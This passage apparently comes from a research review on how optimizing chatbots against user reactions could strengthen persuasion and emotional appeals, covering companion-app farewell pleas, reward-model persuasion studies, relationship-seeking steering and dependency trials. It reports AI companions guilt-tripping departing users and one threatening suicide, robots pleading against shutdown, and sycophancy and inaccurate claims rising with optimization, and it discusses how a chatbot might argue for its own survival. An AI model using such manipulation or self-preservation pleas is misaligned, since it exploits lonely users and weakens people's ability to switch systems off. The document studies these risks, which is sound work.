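The apps in the audit had not reached that point. Fewer than one in six of their manipulative replies were curiosity hooks, while one in five were needy pleas. If each tested line is typical of its tactic, the apps' mix would draw about 1.6 further messages per goodbye. A company could more than double that by sending only curiosity hooks, without writing anything new, so the first and easiest gain would come from switching tactics rather than making the pleas sadder.

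This result doesn't show that optimization would always eliminate distress. The needy plea still drew four times as many messages as the neutral reply, so a small search that never found a curiosity hook could easily select a plea. The team also tested only one line for each tactic, which can't show how much needy pleas vary, and the best of a thousand pleas might draw more messages than this hook.

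A search could also combine the two. A reply such as "Before you go, there's something I've been scared to tell you" uses fear to arouse curiosity, and it might avoid the irritation that an open demand provokes. Nobody has tested such lines against the originals, but an automated search would routinely try them.

The choice of outcome matters too. Fear did little to prolong a chat, but it raised the share of people who refused to switch the robot off from 2% to 30%. The two experiments differ in almost every other way, so their effect sizes aren't comparable. Still, a developer who selected for users refusing to switch a system off, or paying to keep a companion running, might keep the displays that a developer who selected for conversation length would discard.

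It is also unclear whether the farewell experiment measured emotional appeals before or after optimization. Horstmann and colleagues wrote their robot's plea themselves, and no one had tuned it. The farewell lines came from commercial apps whose makers may already have selected replies based on users' reactions. If they had, the measured effect of the apps' needy plea already includes some of the gain from optimization, and further optimization could add less than it seems. The apps' mix of tactics suggests that their makers had not tuned hard to keep users messaging after a goodbye. They may have tuned for something else, such as subscriptions or return visits, and ended up with needy companions as a side effect.

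### Guilt in longer relationships

The participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, which is the strongest reason to doubt that needy pleas are weak. Guilt usually arises between people who are already close, and De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that it would matter in a single short conversation. A plea like "I need you" is odd from a stranger but may not be from a companion that someone has talked to every night for a year.

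Their third experiment does not settle this. It varied the length of the conversation before the goodbye, with 1,160 adults, and the curiosity hook worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15. But 15 minutes is too short to form a relationship, and the experiment did not test the needy plea, whose effect is most likely to grow with closeness. Horstmann's friendly conversation, which did not stop people from switching the robot off, also lasted no more than 15 minutes.

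Interviews with people in real relationships with AI companions suggest the opposite. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion for between one month and two years. Most also shared chat excerpts. Several described feeling obliged to look after the companion. One woman said that after she told her companion good morning, he repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and she "kept swearing" that she did. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was wrong. Another woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything".

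The first woman's account is also relevant to the defense that De Freitas and colleagues describe. She knew that some of her companion's messages might be the platform nudging her to chat, but she still came to feel that he experienced time only through their conversations and might need the company more than she did. Perhaps recognizing a tactic protects people less once they care about the AI companion that seems to be using it.

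*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of accounts relevant to teenagers, also reports that some companion users felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or pursuing relationships offline. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) finds that users whose companions disappear in an update or shutdown describe grief comparable to losing a person, and that this grief tends to be most intense among users who see the companion as very humanlike. Users who expect to grieve have an extra reason to give in to a plea, compared with experiment participants who had no prior relationship with the system.

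Even so, closeness does not make every plea effective. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants tried to leave a possessive character on Character.AI and got the reply "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself". The relationship ended, and the threat left her afraid to try another. Another user had modeled the character on a mentally ill figure from a book, so the line may have come from the persona rather than an effort to retain her.

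These accounts show that pleas can cause guilt and hesitation in long relationships, but not how often they do or how many people stay as a result. Chen and Hiniker recruited mainly through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, where people with strong feelings about their companions are easy to find. Ten of the 16 people they recruited were still in the relationship. Most users who found a needy companion off-putting in the first week, as many of the paid participants did within 15 minutes, would have left before forming a relationship, so the study would have missed them.

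## Experiments that optimize AI for persuasion

To measure how much optimization could improve on these baselines, researchers would have to record how people react to many messages, optimize a system on those reactions, and test the result on new people. Nobody seems to have done this with pleas, but the political reward model described earlier is an example with arguments.

To build and test that model, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. British adults rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a 100-point scale, chatted with a language model instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statements again. The average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. The team counts 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so the number of individuals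 was 42,357. The effects below are the differences, in points on that scale, between the final opinions of people a model tried to persuade and those of a control group.

### How the reward model chose replies

People gave their opinions only before and after a chat, so the data didn't show which of the model's replies had changed their minds. The team therefore fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o as a reward model, which read a conversation up to some point and predicted how persuasive it would be by the end. It was trained on finished conversations with known results. If conversations with a certain kind of reply tended to end in a large shift in opinion, the reward model would learn to predict a large shift whenever such a reply appeared.

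In new conversations, the team used the reward model for best-of-N selection at every turn. The persuading model wrote 12 drafts, or 20 in the third experiment, and the reward model scored each as a continuation of that conversation.

For comparison, the team fine-tuned open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table shows the gain from each method and from other changes that the team tested or estimated.

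| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Reward model added to open-source models | 2.32 |
| Prompt to supply facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt to persuade | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Reward model added to models that companies had already trained extensively | 0.63 |
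| Personalization | 0.43 |
| Imitation of successful conversations | 0.26 (not reliably above zero) |

The reward model made the open-source models about a third more persuasive, from a baseline of 7.3 points. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, is small enough to run on a laptop. According to the team's 2025 preprint, its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

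The commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. They gained nothing in the second experiment and 0.80 points in the third. Switching from 12 drafts to 20 can explain only a little of that difference, because it raises the expected gain by only about 15%. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variation to choose from.

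Imitation may have failed because of something like the winner's curse. Some conversations end in a large shift because the participant was easy to persuade or gave a careless second rating. A model that copies those conversations learns replies that weren't especially persuasive. The reward model had an advantage because it also learned from unsuccessful conversations.

If a reward model strengthened a farewell plea by the same proportions, a plea that keeps 20 of every 100 departing users would keep about 26 with the larger gain and 21 with the smaller one. Even these estimates may be too high, because the political persuasion system could choose the best draft about seven times per conversation, while a farewell offers only one or two chances.

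However, the reward model had a limitation that a company could easily remove. It chose only among 12 drafts that the persuading model had written under the same instructions, so if the prompt called for stories, every draft contained stories. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues consider their gain a likely lower bound. The reward model had little opportunity to change tactics, whereas the easiest improvement in the farewell experiment was to switch from a needy plea to a curiosity hook.

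The largest gain in the table came from a company's ordinary product update. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference probably lies in post-training, the adjustments a developer makes after a model's initial training on text. OpenAI's methods are opaque, but it presumably wasn't trying to make the model more persuasive about British politics. A developer may therefore make a chatbot much more persuasive by accident, even more than a deliberate search would. The same could be true of emotional appeals.

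### Personalization and the combined effect

The team tried three ways of tailoring arguments to the individual. They gave the model each person's initial rating and reasons for it, fine-tuned models on conversations that included personal details such as age, political party and trust in AI, and gave the same kind of details to the reward model. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

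Other experiments also found little benefit. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2025) reports that messages tailored to the individual were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim et al., 2025), GPT-4 wrote to 4,955 Americans in the language of a political party. Overall, messages in the voice of the reader's own party were no more persuasive than GPT-4's ordinary messages, which were already at least as persuasive as those of professional political consultants.

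A companion app could personalize its messages far more deeply than the political models, which had a short questionnaire and a paragraph of reasons. A companion may have a year of conversations about someone's loneliness, family and past breakups. It could use them both to choose arguments and to make pleas that would make no sense to anyone else, such as "You said nobody stayed when you were ill, and I did." We can't tell from these experiments how well such pleas would work.

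Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt, personalization and training. They used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each conversation would be from its settings alone, then looked at the actual results of the 500 with the highest predictions. In the version of the paper that *Science* accepted, those conversations shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2.

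The winner's curse should have little effect on this estimate, because the team chose conversations by their predicted results and then reported the actual ones. But the 69% improvement overstates how much optimization adds to a good system, because the average of 9.4 includes some weak models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.8 points without a reward model, and the best combination scored about a third higher than that.

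### Facts, stories and moral appeals

The model was most persuasive when prompted to supply facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Storytelling was less persuasive than facts. The basic prompt outperformed both moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before arguing.

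Strategies that produced more fact-checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim added about 0.3 points. The top 500 conversations averaged 22.5 claims, four times the usual number. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect. For open-source models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from comparing prompts, but it suggests that the reward model selected mostly for something else. It may have selected for more relevant claims or a friendlier tone. Counting claims would not show whether it was also partly selecting for emotion.

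The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the facts prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, down from 78% with other prompts. The reward model lowered the open-source models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and in the top 500 conversations 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because when the team told one model to fabricate information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. A system that tries to produce as many claims as possible may make more mistakes.

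The advantage of facts has not held up for every newer model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same type of facts prompt on seven models from four companies, in two experiments with 19,145 people, and found no overall advantage. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20.4 percentage points with a plain instruction to persuade, but by only 11.0 with the facts prompt. The facts prompt seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 by about 3 points each, which is within the margin of error. GPT-5's drop is more convincing because an earlier GPT model also did worse with the facts prompt in the first experiment.

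Chen and colleagues then had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Heavy use of sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how far people's opinions moved. Opinions moved less when the chatbot challenged the user's position, and most when it suggested something to do, such as calling a state representative. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest action to someone who is already being persuaded, so the suggestion may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause. The experiments covered only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants.

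These results don't prove that emotional appeals are weak. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the psychological strategies may be less persuasive when an AI uses them, for instance if people think it has less empathy than a person. If so, a story or moral appeal could be more persuasive from an AI companion that users already see as caring than it was from these political chatbots.

### Against expert persuaders

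Headroom also depends on how good human designers are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, using 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They didn't train the AI models on people's responses or use a reward model. For the political experiments, they gave commercial models the facts prompt, and participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

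Ordinary people recruited online shifted opinion by 4.7 points. The team also ran a three-week tournament with 1,154 competitors and invited roughly the top tenth to take part in the study. These winners shifted opinion by 7.2 points, though they also had better pay and more practice than the ordinary group. A third group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, while the AI averaged about 14.

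Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practice against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they scored 9.7 points, which was not a statistically reliable improvement, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

When the researchers held the AI to a length and speed similar to the coached debaters', it lost its lead and did exactly as well as they did. Without limits, it had written 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. With the limits, it made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. People also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. They felt less understood too, but that rating fell only about half as much.

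If AI persuades better mainly because it produces more material, its advantage should be small in a single goodbye and larger in a long conversation about, say, whether the chatbot is conscious. The needy farewell from the companion apps is twelve words long, and a designer can write that as easily as a model can. A model can also draft thousands of short pleas for a search to choose from, but this experiment didn't test that advantage.

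When the team contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A company that wanted a lasting change would have to keep repeating the message, which is easy to do in a product that people use every day.

### Donations and petitions

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, some chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, some with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and some with an AI about an unrelated topic.

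The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the unrelated chat, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence, which is the source of the claim that AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain. The canvassers also had to work in text, without their voices or faces.

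The AI was instructed to persuade people with concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants then rated their partner on seven ways of encouraging donations, including emotion, and the AI scored higher on all of them. Emotion was not among its three largest leads, which were in helping people plan when and how to give (15 points on a 100-point scale), leading them through a series of growing commitments (12.6), and explaining what their money would do (10.3). These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Facts can also arouse emotion, such as a fact about what £1 does for a hungry child, and because every AI conversation used the same prompt, the experiment can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the feelings they aroused.

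*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models encouraged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs on farms. The second experiment directly compared eight strategies. The one closest to an appeal for sympathy aimed to arouse empathy and moral outrage by using vivid images and asking people to imagine another's situation.

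All eight increased signatures relative to the control group. The strategy that supplied facts about the issue had the smallest effect, 16.2 percentage points, even though facts did so well at changing opinions. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies had the largest effect (23.7 points), followed by making concrete plans (21.2) and building up commitments (20.6). The emotional strategy fell between the facts and the commitments.

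The narrow range suggests that searching among broad strategies wouldn't make AI much better at persuading people to take this kind of action. Searching among individual messages, which the experiment didn't compare, might help more.

The petition experiments also suggest that a reward model trained on opinions would predict behavior poorly. The correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither differed reliably from zero, though with so few conditions the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. A developer who wanted users to pay to keep a companion running would probably do better to train on payments than on how sorry users said they felt.

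The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the cause, but increased signatures mainly among those who already did. If this holds for AI, a chatbot's pleas would work mainly on users who are already fond of the chatbot.

None of these experiments selected replies by how much people donated, and no published study seems to have optimized an appeal for sympathy this way, for either a charity or an AI.

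### What an AI could argue on its own behalf

A chatbot that asks for sympathy seems to have few facts to offer. A charity can say what a pound will buy, but a chatbot that says it is afraid can't provide a figure or a source that settles whether it is. If facts are what make AI persuasive, optimization should strengthen displays of distress less than it strengthens political arguments.

But a chatbot can make many claims about itself without good evidence. It could describe what deletion would do to its memories, count the conversations it would lose, and name philosophers who think machines might be conscious. In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants were largely unable to tell them apart. People could in principle have checked those claims, which were about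 public policy, but nobody can check a claim about how shutdown feels to a machine.

Instructions to be truthful might limit such appeals. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for conspiracy theories in experiments with 3,996 Americans. The models increased belief in the theories, but much less when the prompt told them to provide only accurate information. The same instruction would rule out invented memories. Whether it would rule out "I'm scared" depends on what the developer has trained the model to treat as accurate.

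Facts are also more relevant to some outcomes than others. The belief that an AI is conscious is an opinion, so a long argument full of facts may well strengthen it. For actions, the donation and petition results point toward asking people for plans and promises. A companion that asks "What time will you be back tomorrow?" and then "Do you promise?" asks for both without showing any distress. Optimizing for return visits might produce these questions before it produced a more effective plea.

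A chatbot that begs for its life could be less persuasive than the political chatbots because it is asking for something for itself, whereas they argued for policies that made no difference to them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of British policy arguments, reports that telling people about a chatbot's intent to persuade makes it less persuasive. A chatbot that pleads openly also reveals this intent, which could weaken its plea in the same way.

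In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants debated questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw it as a machine whose position they could not change. If an AI's display of distress leads people to think of it as someone with feelings, they may start to argue with it again, as some of De Freitas's participants did with the needy chatbot.

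### Persuasion that people did not ask for

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation about a topic the researchers had chosen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

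Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political debate. The study tested a fixed instruction, so it doesn't show how far a covert system could move opinion if its developer optimized it on users' reactions over the eight weeks.

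Other evidence suggests that a chatbot has to argue a case at some length to persuade people. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models persuaded people when researchers told the models to take a side, but that ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the impressive results in studies have not led to real-world persuasion, even though every political campaign can use these models.

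A companion app has much less trouble getting people's attention. Its users open it to talk about feelings and relationships, often for hours a week, and it can tell them it missed them without waiting for a topic like economic policy to come up. The 1-point result is therefore a poor guide to what eight weeks of emotional appeals could do. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the chatbot was warm in every conversation, and four weeks were enough to shift people's belief that AI is really conscious.

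## Trials that vary how strongly an AI seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with the user and measured how people responded to each of five strengths over a month. They varied only this quality and did not search for the most moving display. The resulting dose-response curve shows which strength a developer would settle on if they could adjust nothing else.

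### How the team adjusted the chatbot

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's output in a chosen direction. A multiplier, λ, sets how hard it pushes:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector.

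To find their vector, Kirk and colleagues had language models write about 16,000 examples, each containing one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They then trained the vector so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The underlying model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, stayed the same.

At λ = +1 the chatbot was warm and sociable. It joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own, gradually revealed more about itself and acted as though it was invested in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was ordinary Llama. The behaviors at +1 are attachment displays. The team's definition doesn't include pleas or a fear of shutdown, so the results are only indirect evidence about distress displays.

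A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but it gives less control. In the team's tests, raising λ by one unit increased relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a 10-point scale. The equivalent change in a written prompt increased it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 0.78 in GPT-4o. Users can also change a prompted chatbot's persona more easily. When simulated users asked the chatbot to act more like a close friend or more like a tool, prompted models shifted by about 4 points and steered models by less than 0.25.

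The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. As λ rose from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's score on tests of sycophancy went from 37% to 89%. This complicates all the results below, because some people who liked the warm versions may have liked the agreement rather than the warmth.

The 2,028 participants in the main trial chatted for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, each with a version of the chatbot randomly set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The team also randomized the topic (emotional and personal matters or debates about British policy) and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later, to separate the effect of one conversation with a warm chatbot from that of daily conversations.

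### The peak at 0.5

The table compares the two warm versions (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1). All outcomes are on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Setting with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | 0.5 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | 0.5 |
| Sadness when the week's chats ended | +6.0 | 0.5 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | 0.5 |
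| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | 0.5 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 | 1.0 |

Kirk and colleagues compare the fall beyond 0.5 to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Too much emotion, or claims of a life the chatbot can't have had, may be more than people will accept from a machine. The needy farewells that annoyed De Freitas's participants may have failed for a similar reason. Garbled writing doesn't explain the fall, because in a calibration study with 297 people, the strongest setting made the text barely less coherent.

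Commercial chatbots were already close to the peak. The team scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly they sought relationships, and the median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28. How much more engaging would it become at 0.5? For a rough answer, suppose that engagement follows a parabola with its top at 0.5:

engagement = maximum − c(λ − 0.5)².

The 7.4-point gap between the warm and cold versions makes c about 4.9. Moving from 0.28 to 0.5 then gains 4.9 × 0.22², or about a quarter of a point out of 100. The team's own curve has an extra term that lets engagement fall faster on the warm side, but the gain still stays below one point unless engagement drops by more than about seven points between 0.5 and 1.

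On this evidence, a developer could have gained almost no engagement just by making a typical 2025 chatbot warmer. The typical chatbot may have passed the peak since then. Scores in the team's sample were rising by 0.95 points a year on the 10-point scale, and the distance from 0.28 to 0.5 is about half a point, which that trend would cover in seven months. But the peak was measured with Llama 3.1, which was much smaller than the leading models at the time of the trial. A model that writes more convincingly might be able to show more warmth before putting people off.

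### Why a different display could do better

The steering vector changes many behaviors together. At 1.0 the chatbot jokes more, asks for more closeness, simulates more emotion and makes more claims about its own experiences, and the trial can't show which of these put people off. If it was the invented experiences, a chatbot that dropped them and kept everything else at full strength could score higher than any of the five versions. A search over messages could find that combination because it would score each reply as a whole. Kirk and colleagues could only vary the strength of one fixed mix of behaviors, and the best strength for one mix rarely gives the highest score possible across all mixes.

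The team also chose the direction of that line without using people's reactions. Language models wrote the training examples, and the team picked the vector that changed relationship-seeking most while doing the least harm to coherence. A developer optimizing against human responses would pick the vector that people responded to most, which could point in a quite different direction.

A company could probably also do better than using one setting for everybody. Before the trials, participants said what they wanted from an AI and whether it was acceptable for one to express emotions. Their answers divided them into sceptics (44%) and enthusiasts (56%). If enthusiasts can enjoy more warmth than sceptics before it becomes too much, a company that adjusted the setting for each user would do better than one that gave everyone 0.5.

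Memory made less difference. Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but this had no effect on how engaging they found it. Warmth may have made real memory partly redundant. Even among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalized than those with a cold one. However, a chatbot has little to remember from a month of short chats, whereas companion apps can draw on years of conversation.

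### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it out or continue). The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. A gambler may feel a stronger urge to gamble each year while enjoying it less.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by having people rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so boredom with warmth accounts for only about half of the change. People also got used to a chatbot that made no effort to befriend them. They never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

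The team measured wanting by participants' sadness when the week's conversations ended. This sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions. The difference in growth was small and only just statistically significant. It would widen the warmest version's lead over the coldest by about 4 points between the first week and the fourth. Most of the overall rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose a paid task as well as the chatbot. Losing the task may explain why sadness rose even among people with the cold versions, but not why it rose more with the warmer ones.

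The team then sorted participants by whether each measure had gone up or down for them over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues worry about the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they call a signal of dependency. It is a weak signal for any one person because the classification ignores the size of the changes, so someone whose sadness rose by a point and whose enjoyment fell by a point would count. Warmth added one such person for every 23 exposed to it, which implies rates of roughly 25% with the warm versions and 21% with the cold ones. The difference was larger between people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot, the combination closest to a companion app, and people who discussed politics with a cold one, at one additional person for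 every 11.

People's behavior at the end roughly fits this pattern. When told that the servers would shut down, people had twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye after a month of chats as after a single chat. Warmth made a difference only after the month, with the most goodbyes at moderate settings. But the coldest version also drew many, and 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards, about five times the rate for the other versions. Perhaps they had hoped for some warmth at the end and didn't get any.

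People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, but this effect faded over the month, and the team found no difference in emotional or social health between the warm and cold groups. People also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and this decline was faster with the warm versions. Growing attachment would be less of a concern if the warm versions had made people happier, since good friendships also become less exciting and more important.

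### What single-session ratings reward

A developer who collected ratings only from single conversations, as is usual, would see the 11-point advantage but could not tell that most of it would disappear within a month.

The most engaging dose probably also changes. In the team's statistical model, the dose-response curve's slope changes over time, but its curvature doesn't. If the same is true of the parabola above, the shrinking advantage moves its peak from about 0.7 in the first session to about 0.3 in the twentieth. The peak would move less if engagement fell more steeply on the warm side. Feedback-based training on first impressions would therefore make a chatbot warmer than its regular users enjoy. By the fourth week, the extra warmth would lower engagement by only about one point, so the developer might never notice the mistake.

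A company that optimized for return visits over months could go wrong in the other direction. Return visits may depend more on wanting than on liking, and the extra sadness that came with warmth was growing while the extra enjoyment was shrinking. Long-term optimization could therefore maintain a level of warmth that users had stopped enjoying. It is unclear, though, whether sadness on a Friday predicts return visits. Participants who felt sadder also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, but both measures were self-reported, and the trial paid participants to come back.

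### Beliefs about consciousness

The trial found no peak for one outcome, the belief that AI assistants are conscious and have feelings. The team measured this belief by averaging answers to questions about whether AI assistants are really conscious, feel emotions, are aware of their own existence, are hurt by insults and are pleased by thanks.

The average grew slowly with warmth, by about 3.3 points per unit of λ, so going from the median 2025 model to the strongest setting would add only 2 or 3 points. Most participants still thought that AI is not conscious. The team left out stronger settings because they degraded the model's performance, so the trial can't establish the maximum effect.

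Other features of companion apps also made AI seem more conscious. Emotional conversations increased this impression by 5.4 points, and memory increased it by 4.5. If these effects add to the 11 points from warmth, a warm chatbot that remembers its users and discusses their feelings would seem about 21 points more conscious than a cold one without memory that discusses policy.

A single warm chat had no such lasting effect, although it may have shifted beliefs briefly, since the team didn't ask about them until a month later. An experiment that shows people one message and asks about consciousness could easily miss the effect of a product that they use every day. The questions were about AI assistants in general, so a few weeks with one chatbot had changed what people believed about all of them, including systems that make no display.

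### Do people come back when nobody pays them?

The strongest contrary evidence is about whether people keep using a companion chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among those who answered a survey four weeks after the study ended, 62% of the word-game players had continued for at least a few days, compared with 22% of the Replika users. By then, 6 of 65 people in the Replika group were still using it, while 26 of 65 in the word-game group were still playing. Replika also had no overall effect on loneliness or social health.

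Wordle is a demanding comparison because it gives millions of people a reason to return each day for a new puzzle. The researchers had also asked the Replika group not to share sensitive information, which may have kept the relationship shallow. Even so, a commercial companion that its maker had strong reason to make attractive lost most of its users in the study once the payments stopped. Kirk and colleagues' participants reported sadness and an interest in future companionship, but this doesn't show that many of them acted on that interest.

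The 6 people who stayed may matter more to a company than the 59 who didn't. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who most wanted company or someone to talk to at the start were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, with a correlation of 0.40. Those who did reported larger effects on their relationships with other people, most of which they considered good. Emotional displays may have little effect on the average person but considerable effect on people looking for someone to talk to, and an app that optimizes on its remaining users would learn mainly from those people.

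### A more engaging voice

A larger trial by a team from MIT and OpenAI found even less effect from changing a chatbot's manner (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, through text, a neutral voice or a voice instructed to be more expressive and emotionally engaging. The team also varied whether people talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

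People assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. An early version of the paper reported that, after adjustment for time spent, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence than text. But people chose how long to talk, partly in response to the voice, so adjusting for time can distort the comparison. The revised abstract reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. OpenAI likewise found that the more engaging voice did not leave users worse off than the neutral voice or text.

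The doses in the two trials may have been very different, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the British trial. Fang and colleagues changed GPT-4o's manner with a written prompt. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was the model that barely responded to prompts, which had a third of the effect of steering. Those tests used text, so they are only loosely comparable to a trial that used voice. The two trials also measured different things. One used a standard questionnaire about emotional dependence, which measures distress and compulsion, and most participants scored near the bottom of it. The other measured sadness on a 100-point scale, which is a much milder feeling and leaves more room for small changes.

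People who chose to use ChatGPT more ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had. Heavy use might have caused this, or people who were becoming lonelier might have talked to it more. The trial randomly assigned the chatbot's manner but not how long people used it, so it can't show which explanation is right.

### Longer relationships

Some of the apparent effect of a display may come from simply using a chatbot. In the second of two studies in *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already had AI companions started using a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions. If three weeks with a generic chatbot are enough to produce this effect, a better display can add less, at least among people who readily form such bonds.

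No trial has randomized people to a warm or cold chatbot for a year. The nearest evidence is *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. A quarter of the 439 had quit. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described the chatbot at least partly as a companion rose from 173 to 217.

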